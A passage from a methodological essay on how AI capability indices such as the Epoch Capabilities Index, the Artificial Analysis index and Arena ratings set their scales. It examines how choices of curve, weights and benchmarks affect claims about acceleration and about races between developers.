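where v is the variance of the errors and V is the variance of the true levels. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is realistic for recent frontier AI models. If the true levels have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the slope is −0.2 per step, although there is no fatigue at all. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about −0.02. A long series is therefore much safer than a short one, even though it needs more joins.

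Economists also deal with revisions to national income figures, and they keep old editions to see what people knew at the time. The reaction term in a race model needs old editions too, because a developer that responded to a rival in 2025 could have seen only the values published by then. For actual capability, the latest edition is probably better because it uses more data. But it uses the scores of later AI models to estimate earlier capability, so it can't be used to test fairly whether an equation would have predicted those scores. For that, a researcher would have to refit the index using only the scores available at each date.

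### Questions, components and task demands

Several groups have applied item response theory to individual questions, as in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) and *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025). In a question-level model, splitting a benchmark in two has no effect, because the questions and answers stay the same. A benchmark with 16,000 questions also provides more information than one with 50. The disadvantage is that question-level models cover fewer benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that using whole-benchmark scores let them include many more benchmarks, with a wider range of difficulty, than earlier attempts of this kind. A race model that covers several generations of AI needs this range, so their choice seems right until developers and testers publish more individual answers.

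In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto propose that a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores, explain much of the variation between AI models. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training computing power within certain families of AI models. This relation could help forecast capability from a developer's computing budget. But a researcher cannot use a scale that relies on it to test whether computing power drives the race, because part of the answer is built in. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving computing power out of their fit.

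*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025) instead rates the demands that each task makes. A difficulty rating based on what a task requires need not change when new AI models arrive, and a new benchmark can be placed on the scale before any AI model solves it. Two AI models could then be compared without a chain of shared tests. But raters would have to apply the same standards to tasks from different years, and each step on the scale would have to represent the same increase in difficulty before a race equation could use the differences.

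## Whether an index point means the same amount everywhere

A capability index lets researchers compare AI models from different years. A race equation also subtracts index values and turns the differences into rates, which makes sense only if five points near the bottom of the index represent the same gain in capability as five points near the top. The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no published measure of AI meets this condition, and that the apparently equal steps of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from the statistical model behind it.

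Epoch AI disagrees. According to the essay, its FAQ describes the ECI as linear in capability, or at least in "impressiveness", and treats a bend in the index's trend as a real change in the speed of progress. Epoch AI does accept there that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

### How the curve sets the distances

A link function is the curve that a statistical model assumes between latent capability and score. The ECI uses the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50%, 88% and 95% correspond to capabilities about −1, 0, 2 and 3 units from the benchmark's difficulty. Going from 27% to 50% therefore counts as about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. If the link function were a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second.

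Scores on one benchmark cannot show which curve is right, because a researcher can stretch part of the capability scale and bend the curve to match without changing any predicted score. Several benchmarks can settle the matter only if their curves have the same shape. Stretching the top of the scale would bend the curve of a hard benchmark but not that of an easy one, so requiring both to have the same shape rules out the stretching. The ECI imposes this requirement by letting its curves differ in position and steepness but not in shape. The essay calls this assumption dubious, and benchmarks with guessing or faulty tasks clearly violate it.

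Ho and colleagues refitted their index with a clipped straight line in place of the logistic curve. On the clipped line, the score rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variance in scores held out of the fit, and the logistic curve explained 86.4%. AIC and BIC, which measure closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, favoured the logistic curve by 18 points each. Both versions have 253 parameters, so the penalties are equal. The results probably differ because AIC and BIC are calculated from the scores used in the fit.

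An AIC gap of 18 would normally be strong evidence, but that assumes independent errors, which are unlikely for AI models from the same family. The comparison therefore gives little reason to trust the distances that either curve assigns near 0% and 100%. More data could help. Chess organisations, which had many more results than AI researchers do, replaced the normal curve in their rating formula with the logistic because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

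The essay regards the choice between conventional curves as a fairly minor problem because it changes the fine structure of the index but not the overall picture. As evidence, it reports a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the AI models' ranks. However, ranks contain no information about distance, so this correlation also shows that a similar-looking graph is weak evidence about the distances.

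Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, set ECI records. In Epoch AI's table, the correlation between their ECI scores and their ranks is 0.99, but the step from one record to the next varies from 0.3 points (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 6.0 points (o1-mini to o1). A mathematical model of a race between two close rivals depends on steps of this size.

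### Three scales from one fit

Even if the logistic curve is exactly right, the scores do not determine a unique scale. Since WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, an AI model's capability C is the logarithm of its predicted odds of success on that benchmark. A researcher could use the odds themselves, u = e^C, as the measure of capability. If d = e^D is the benchmark's difficulty on the new scale, the predicted score is

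s = u^α/(u^α + d^α)

This equation predicts the same scores as the original, so benchmark results can't distinguish between them. But the frontier's growth of 0.55 units a year on the first scale becomes growth of 73% a year on the second, so whether progress is linear or exponential depends on which scale the researcher chooses.

A third scale is the odds of failure, e^(−C), which fall as capability rises. The next table uses Ho and colleagues' estimates of C from their longer data series: 1.01 for an early GPT-3 model, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5.

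| Measure of progress | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in C | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Rise in odds of success | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| Fall in odds of failure | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Under the same fit, the jump to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the jump to GPT-4 on the first scale, almost four times as large on the second, and smaller on the third.

Ho and colleagues noticed that many people had been less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4. They suggest that releases such as GPT-4o and o3 had made the jump to GPT-5 less noticeable, or that the sparse early data had produced unreliable estimates. The essay's simpler explanation is that nothing in the method guarantees that equal steps on the index will be equally impressive. Any of these could be right, but the FAQ's claim about impressiveness is about people's judgements, which seem to contradict it in this case. Epoch AI could test the claim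 by asking people who have used several AI models to compare pairs of jumps.

Some comparisons of distance need no such test. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the jump from o3 to GPT-5 on every scale that preserves the models' order, because o3 lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The essay also allows that people can often rank differences that do not overlap, at least when one is much larger. It gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, capability is presumably closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. Such judgments rule out absurd scales, but a race equation needs much more precise distances.

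### Rasch's equal steps and Mokken's order

One response is to make stronger assumptions that give the unit a clear meaning. The simplest model in the previous section, σ(C − D), is called the Rasch model. All its questions have the same slope, so one more unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question.

A point on the ECI does not multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark, because benchmarks have different slopes. Ten points multiply an AI model's odds by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but by only about 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

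The essay suggests that researchers could, with a lot of work, assemble benchmarks with nearly identical slopes and fit a Rasch model to them. They would then have to validate the scale on other data, because benchmarks selected to fit the model can't confirm it. Even then, equal steps on the scale would only be equal steps in the log-odds of answering this kind of question correctly. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first pupil's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times as high. Few people would conclude that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at maths, and few would expect converting the odds to log-odds to solve the problem.

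*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives a FrontierMath example in which a gain of 20 percentage points on a set of 300 problems means 60 more problems solved. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been similar and required one skill that the model previously lacked. These explanations imply very different amounts of progress, but converting the percentages to log-odds cannot distinguish them.

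Mokken scaling, named after the Dutch researcher Robert Mokken, takes the opposite approach and assumes much less. It requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, so the curve relating ability to success can have a different shape for each benchmark. Suppose three AI models score 20%, 50% and 90% on one test and 5%, 30% and 60% on another. Capability values of 0, 1 and 2 fit these scores perfectly, but so do values of 0, 1 and 10. The method can show that the models are in the same order on both tests, but not how far apart they are.

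The ECI lies between Rasch and Mokken scaling. Its fixed curve shape gives it distances, which Mokken scaling lacks, but because its slopes vary, a given distance doesn't always correspond to the same change in odds. A Rasch scale would suit a race in which the prize depends on the odds of completing a fixed type of task. For most other races, a researcher would still have to show how capability relates to the log-odds.

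### The same dispute over human tests

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a point means the same amount everywhere on a scale, and IQ is the simplest example. In the classical method, testers rank people by their total marks and convert the ranks to scores that follow a bell curve. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 84th, while going from 130 to 145 moves a person from about the 98th to the 99.9th. The method defines these steps as equal, so no test result could show that they are unequal.

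More modern tests use item response theory, but the psychologist Joel Michell objects that this method still assumes ability is a measurable quantity. In one argument that the essay discusses, he considers questions that everyone below a certain ability fails and everyone else passes. Someone who passes the ten easiest questions is then ahead of someone who passes nine, but the answers don't show by how much. The scale would therefore lose its supposedly equal intervals just when the questions became perfectly reliable.

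One could reply that a perfectly sharp question is not a better measure of ability, because it only shows which side of a threshold somebody is on, while a gradually rising chance of success gives more information. This reply works only if the gradual rise reflects ability rather than noise in the test.

Michell's argument is especially relevant to an index that uses whole benchmarks. Suppose every task has a sharp threshold. An AI model's score is then the proportion of tasks whose threshold is below its capability, so the benchmark's curve shows how the designers distributed the difficulty of the tasks. Assuming a logistic curve means assuming that task difficulties follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. If the designers had included more tasks of medium difficulty and fewer hard ones, the same AI models would have produced a curve with a different shape. Real tasks don't have perfectly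 sharp thresholds, but the spread of task difficulty still affects the shape of the curve.

The closest parallel to the ECI is vertical scaling, which joins school tests across grades to measure how much pupils learn. Depending on the method, the joined scale may show pupils' abilities spreading out or bunching together as they get older, and there is little evidence to decide which is right. According to the essay, test developers may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI has around 50 benchmarks and 200 AI models, most of which have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

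The choice of scale can change conclusions that matter for policy. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang relabelled American children's reading scores without changing the children's order. In one survey, plausible relabellings reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white children in the early school years, and in another they greatly reduced that growth. Researchers face the same kind of question when they use a race model to study whether a follower is falling further behind in points.

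Averages and regressions on test scores still often give sensible answers when the scale is imperfect, because many of their conclusions are about which group is ahead or whether two things rise together. Claims about acceleration or the growth of a gap are more easily wrong on such a scale.

### Evidence for an acceleration in 2024

The most important example for AI is the apparent acceleration of 2024. Ho and colleagues placed the break in April, when the slope of the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They had set a doubling of the slope as the threshold for detecting an acceleration, so the result fell just short. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7.

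The detector's false-positive rate averages 38%, so a detection multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by only about 2.6, even if the detector catches every real one. The rate also leaves out false positives caused by a change in the kind of benchmark, because Ho and colleagues' simulations test only whether random noise can look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues describe simulated benchmarks that become steadily harder, but they do not mention any change in steepness.

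A later analysis by Epoch AI compares two groups of AI models instead of two periods. It finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The slower rate depends heavily on one AI model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. A least-squares line through the ten non-reasoning record-holders in Epoch AI's table rises by 6.4 points a year with that model and 10.8 without it. Leaving it out lowers the ratio between the two groups' slopes from about 2.2 to 1.3.

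GPT-4 has this much influence because the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. Over the following year, the non-reasoning record rose by 11.1 points. This is consistent with an acceleration in early 2024, before reasoning models were released, but the evidence that progress was slow in the year before Claude 3 Opus is weak, because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were 120.8 and Claude 3 Opus's estimate were correct, the record would have risen by 5.7 points in that year, not 0.3.

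The comparison also assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. The non-reasoning record-holders range from 126.2 to 137.6 and the reasoning ones from 136.6 to 162.5. The two groups overlap by only one point, so their speeds measure progress on different parts of the scale. If points above 137 represent less capability than points below it, the index exaggerates the difference in speed.

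Comparing dates is safer. OpenAI's o1-mini came out in September 2024, and the first non-reasoning record-holder in the table with a higher value was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. This lead of five and a half months is the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, but it is uncertain because the two models' intervals overlap.

### Agreement among four measures

The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examines four measures:

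- the ECI
- the logarithm of the time horizon at a 50% success rate
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, measured the curve's prediction errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. To check whether a burst of releases had made progress look faster, it also ran the analysis on daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

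The first three measures showed an acceleration. Overall, a separate straight line for each group fitted them best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact pattern of growth. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

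This method guards against overfitting better than Ho and colleagues' detector does, because a curve that bends to fit noise will usually predict badly. It does not address the scale problem, because a curve can predict future values of an index well even if the index's points are unequal, as long as they stay unequal in the same way.

Agreement between measures is good evidence only if their errors are independent. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train AI models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues more generally that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may be worth only about three independent observations.

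### Faster progress or sharper benchmarks

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* proposes that a change in the benchmarks caused some or all of the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. In the essay's refit of the public data, the slopes of these benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to restrain large values.

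The fit estimates each benchmark's slope, so steeper benchmarks do not by themselves distort the index. If log-odds rise twice as fast on a benchmark with twice the slope, dividing one by the other gives the correct gain in capability. If the fit missed the change in steepness entirely, steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2, about the size of the increase that Ho and colleagues found. Steeper benchmarks could therefore explain that increase only if something made the correction fail.

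The essay's reason is that the newer benchmarks measure a different mixture of skills. Suppose AI models' general knowledge grows steadily by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15. If the available benchmarks measure only knowledge until 2024 and only reasoning afterwards, the index will speed up from 5 points a year to 15, even though neither skill has accelerated. Correcting the slopes will not fix this, because the newer benchmarks measure a different skill rather than measuring the old one more sharply.

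Benchmark designers' incentives can create this kind of problem even if no developer tunes its AI model for a particular test. When existing tests cannot separate the leading models, researchers want new tests that can, and these will often focus on whatever the leading models are beginning to do well.

The results for the four measures loosely fit the essay's explanation. WeirdML V2, the measure that shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so newer benchmarks cannot have changed its mix of skills. Its slope is also relatively low. The mathematics index has only one component from before 2024, MATH Level 5, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the index's other benchmarks. The mathematics index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's, though the essay says this may be wishful thinking. The essay makes a similar argument about the tasks behind the time horizon.

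Epoch AI has another explanation for why WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration. The benchmark gives an AI model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be easy to miss.

The essay acknowledges that its evidence is weak. An accurate index would produce the same pattern if newer benchmarks happened to be steeper. Most of the test results come from recent models, so very easy and very hard benchmarks may appear to have low slopes because nearly all their scores are close to 0% or 100%. Some missing release dates also had to be looked up, and the division at 2024 was arbitrary. The essay did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, partly because removing so much data could also hide a real acceleration.

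A better test would give AI models from before and after 2024 the same broad set of tasks, with the same mix of skills throughout. If reasoning had been improving quickly all along, the older models' results on reasoning tasks would show it. If they didn't, the acceleration would probably be real, at least for reasoning. Current evidence, taken together, makes some acceleration in mathematics and programming more likely than not, but how large it is and how far it extends beyond those fields are much less certain.

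The best mix of skills for an index in a race model depends on the role capability plays in the equations. If capability determines revenue from programming tools, a shift towards coding benchmarks may make the index more suitable. But the model should then use the same mix for earlier years too. Otherwise the change in mix could look like rivals reacting more strongly to each other.

### What a ratio of slopes can support

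The size of an acceleration has begun to matter outside academic research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a document describing the model's abilities and risks, uses a slope ratio calculated on the company's own version of the index. A slope ratio is the rate of progress after some date divided by the rate before it, so a value of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed.

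This ratio is a sensible statistic on an interval scale because changing the unit or zero leaves it unchanged. Two versions of the index that differ only in their anchor models therefore give the same ratio. But using different benchmarks or AI models can change it, so a company's ratio may differ from one calculated from Epoch AI's data.

A nonlinear change of scale has a much larger effect. Take Ho and colleagues' two slopes, and compare progress in the year before the break with progress in the year after it. The same fit gives three different answers:

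| Measure of capability | Progress after the break divided by progress before |
|---|---|
| C | 1.95 |
| Odds of success on WinoGrande | 3.3 |
| Odds of failure on WinoGrande, counting a fall as progress | 1.2 |

All three ratios are above 1, so progress sped up on every one of these scales, but the size of the speedup depends on the scale. A rule that required action when the rate of progress doubled would apply only on the second scale, even though the AI models and their benchmark scores are identical. The log-odds scale treats successes and failures symmetrically and is already the standard choice, but neither advantage is evidence that equal steps on it are equal amounts of capability.

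The ratio is also sensitive to ordinary measurement error when the later period is short. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points above and below its score. If the latest slope came from two models released six months apart, a 3-point error in the second model's score would change that slope by 6 points a year, compared with a recent trend of 14 points a year.

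## Weighted averages, head-to-head ratings and what one number leaves out

An assumed curve determines the distances between ECI scores. Newspapers and governments more often quote simpler numbers, which come from averaging test results or counting people's votes. Both kinds of number have a clearer unit than the ECI, but neither unit is a unit of capability.

### An average of test results

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which is an average of an AI model's test results with fixed weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for the current version, 5.0.1, in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and gives each category a weight of 25%. In Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories, for an overall score of 26.0.

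Most of the index is a weighted share of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI model carries out by typing commands, has a weight of 10%, so ten more percentage points on it add one index point, whether the score rises from 10% to 20% or from 85% to 95%. The index is therefore compressed at the top and bottom as its tests are, and it flattens when they saturate.

Artificial Analysis replaces saturated tests, so scores from before and after a change aren't directly comparable. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out. Scores then climbed until September 2026, when two updates in quick succession removed a saturated science test and made the coding tasks harder. The next table compares scores from July and the August update with those on version 4.3.

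| AI model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

The best score was 63 in early August and 53 in September, so a researcher who joined the two versions of the index into one series would conclude that the frontier had fallen ten points in a month. Adding a constant to the new scores would not correct this, because Fable 5 fell by 10 points and Sol by 12. The two versions average different tests and so measure different quantities, which means two AI models with the same old score can have different new ones.

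A new version of an index can even change the ranking of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2 of its index, but less than a week later the two were tied at 53 on version 4.3. OpenAI's gain from Sol to Astra was 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3. A race model needs scores from a single version, which means running old AI models on the new tests, where many of them will score near the bottom of the scale.

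In the published results, most of those 6 points come from two tests. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. At a weight of 5%, the difference adds about 2 points. Astra's 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench adds another 1.9. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Astra did worse than Sol. These differences might have very different effects in a race model that links capability to revenue, but the index adds them together.

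### From votes to ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LM Arena, is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some AI models face stronger opponents. Arena first used the Elo system from chess and now uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength θ_i and assumes that

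P(i beats j) = θ_i/(θ_i + θ_j)

An AI model with strength 3 wins three votes for every one it loses to a model with strength 1, or 75%. Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change these probabilities, so strength is on a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. The Rasch model has the same form, with an exam question in place of the opponent.

Leaderboards usually publish a logarithm of strength, R = 400 log₁₀ θ plus a constant, which turns the formula into the one that chess players know:

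P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

On this customary scale, a lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning a vote, wherever the two AI models are on the scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the rating model predicts that A will beat C in 76% of votes, even if no one has compared A and C directly. That prediction can be wrong, for instance if C is good at the kind of prompt A handles badly.

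A rating point thus has an exact meaning, but it measures success at winning votes against other entrants on the prompts that Arena's users choose to send. Suppose one AI model wins 80% of votes against another on hard prompts, while on easy prompts the two answer equally well and split the votes evenly. If half the prompts are easy, the first model wins 65% of all votes and leads by 108 points. If the share of easy prompts rises to 80%, it wins 56% and leads by 42 points. The rating gap has more than halved although neither AI model has changed. The gap would also shrink if users kept sending similar prompts while both AI models improved enough to answer more of them well. This is a kind of saturation, even though ratings have no maximum.

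The Artificial Analysis index also uses ratings. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating, which the company converts to a percentage by counting 500 as 0% and 2,500 as 100%. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 index points. The index combines logarithms of winning odds with shares of tasks solved, and how much a rating point counts relative to a solved task depends on the chosen limits of 500 and 2,500. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index when it adds an AI model, so models added later do not change old totals, whereas on the ECI they can.

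### The American lead over China

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), contains the best-known use of ratings to describe an AI race. It compares the highest-rated American and Chinese models on Arena. The last column of the table below is calculated with the Elo formula, ignoring ties.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap | Chance that the American model wins a vote |
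|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o1: 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1: 1,400 | 5 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% |

The gap was much larger in May 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 then had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model on the platform had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point gap gives the higher-rated model an 85% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. The Chinese line in Stanford's chart begins with ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, so some of that early gap may reflect which Chinese models were on Arena at the time.

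Stanford HAI also states the 2026 gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage has no meaning, because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same but the American lead would become 8.4%. A percentage based on the odds is meaningful. The formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 will win about 125 votes for every 100 it loses to Dola-Seed, or about 25% more.

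The report concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed". This is a reasonable description of the votes, although the gap grew by 34 points between the two dates in the table. But the votes don't show that the two countries are equally close in research or cyber operations, which few Arena users are likely to test.

### Private tests and published ratings

A developer can also get a higher rating by entering several versions of an AI model and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million Arena votes and found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the three months leading up to the release of Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the same period, and academic laboratories tested none. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

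As with benchmark scores, choosing the best of several results overstates quality on average, but the size of the effect is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 versions adds about 50 points, though their summary of findings mentions about 100 points from only ten. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

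A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on how much of the gain comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions would be overrated by about 14 points on average. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above their average, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. A spread that large would require either far fewer votes or real differences between the versions.

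Some rating differences between versions of a model are real. When Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice, it got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is almost as large as the American lead over China in March 2026, although these ratings also had wide margins of error. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is good, and new votes will remove the effect of luck on the chosen version's rating. But they won't show whether that version is more capable in general or just better suited to Arena's voters.

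There is some evidence that AI models can be tailored to Arena in this way. Singh and colleagues trained an AI model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result has no bearing on human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. But ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena ratings, so the result is still relevant, although the size of the gain may not carry over.

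The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only some developers knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. The important quantity for a race model is how much each rival actually tested. If one tests 27 versions and the other tests one, part of the rating gap may come from this difference in testing. LMArena planned to mark some heavily tested models' scores as provisional until those models had 2,000 fresh votes, so a researcher would know which ratings to wait for.

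### A second dimension

Even a perfectly fair rating or index gives each AI model only one number. To see how much this leaves out, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. This analysis produces uncorrelated components, the first of which accounts for the most variation between AI models.

The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so it looks like general capability. The second had positive weights on tasks in which an AI model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five AI models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness". The benchmarks with the largest positive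 weights test multi-step work in general, although the component is sometimes described as a contrast between coding and mathematics.

The second component was only slightly larger than would be expected from random data. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which are often from the same developer. This could make a company's models look more alike than they are.

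Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses versions of the ECI for single fields. Most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it is less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity index. Most of them test whether an AI model can exploit a known weakness in software. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

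This index still combines abilities that may develop separately. Epoch AI considers Mythos clearly better at exploiting vulnerabilities but is unsure how much better it is at finding them. Organisations that used it recorded many more serious vulnerabilities, but they also spent far more on looking. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found only one minor vulnerability. No unsaturated benchmark measures how well AI models find vulnerabilities in source code, so an index cannot yet show how much Mythos has improved at this.

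### How the weights choose the leader

Suppose that developers A and B each have a programming score and a mathematics score, and that both improve over a year by specialising further:

| | A: programming | A: mathematics | B: programming | B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55 |
| Year 1 | 70 | 42 | 52 | 65 |

If programming has weight w and mathematics has weight 1 − w, A's index in year 0 is 40 + 20w and B's is 55 − 5w. They are equal when w is 0.6. With more weight on programming, A leads, and with less, B leads. The weights also determine what happens to the gap:

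| Weight on programming | Leader in year 0 | Leader in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | B by 10.0 | B by 14.8 |
| 50% | B by 2.5 | B by 2.5 |
| 80% | A by 5.0 | A by 9.8 |

A's lead in programming has grown from 10 points to 18, and B's lead in mathematics from 15 to 23. With equal weights, these changes cancel out, so the race looks close and unchanged.

Whether equal weights treat the two abilities equally depends on the units of the scores. Doubling the number of points on the mathematics scale would make mathematics count twice as much. The only statement that holds for every choice of positive weights is that a developer ahead in both abilities is ahead overall.

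The weights have to suit the purpose of the index, which in a race model is the role capability plays in the equations. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it appears in that profession's work. Similarly, a model of cyberattack risk should give the most weight to the abilities attackers need.

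### When a race model needs two variables per rival

A single index may contain too little information to be a state variable. Suppose that programming ability x₁ and mathematics ability x₂ have different fatigue constants, a₁ and a₂. The fatigue term for the index is then

−[w·a₁x₁ + (1 − w)·a₂x₂]

This equals a constant times the index for every combination of abilities only if a₁ = a₂. With equal weights, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.1 per year, a developer with 60 in programming and 40 in mathematics loses 17 index points a year to fatigue, while one with 40 in programming and 60 in mathematics loses 13. Both have an index of 50, so knowing the index alone is not enough to predict what either will do next. The same problem arises if developers react more strongly to a rival's progress in one ability than in the other.

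A model also needs two variables when different terms depend on different abilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm's profit and the risk of disaster both depend on one capability. If profit depends mainly on ability at office work and risk mainly on cyber ability, a firm could slow its progress in cyber ability while still improving at office work, but a model with one variable cannot represent that choice.

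Averages also fail when abilities are complements, meaning that one is of little use without the other. A cyberattacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it. If the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. With chances of 90% and 10%, which have the same average, it succeeds only 9% of the time. In a model like Nagaraj and Lee's, with an attacker and a defender, this imbalance could matter more than a few points on a general index.

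There is also a good case for using one variable. AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI, although this is somewhat inflated because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks. A second variable also makes the equations much harder to fit. Richardson's two equations have six constants, but if each rival has two abilities and every ability can affect every other, there are four equations with 20 constants. Few developers have released enough AI models to estimate that many.

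A single variable leaves out a larger share of the differences between AI models when the models are close in general capability. Suppose that general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across several years of AI models, and that a model's score on each of two skills is its general capability plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. The two skills then have a correlation of 0.92. Among AI models released at about the same time, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, which lowers the correlation to 0.5. One variable may therefore be enough to describe how fast the whole field is moving, but not to describe a close race between two developers.

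## Scales with outside units: task length, compute and revenue

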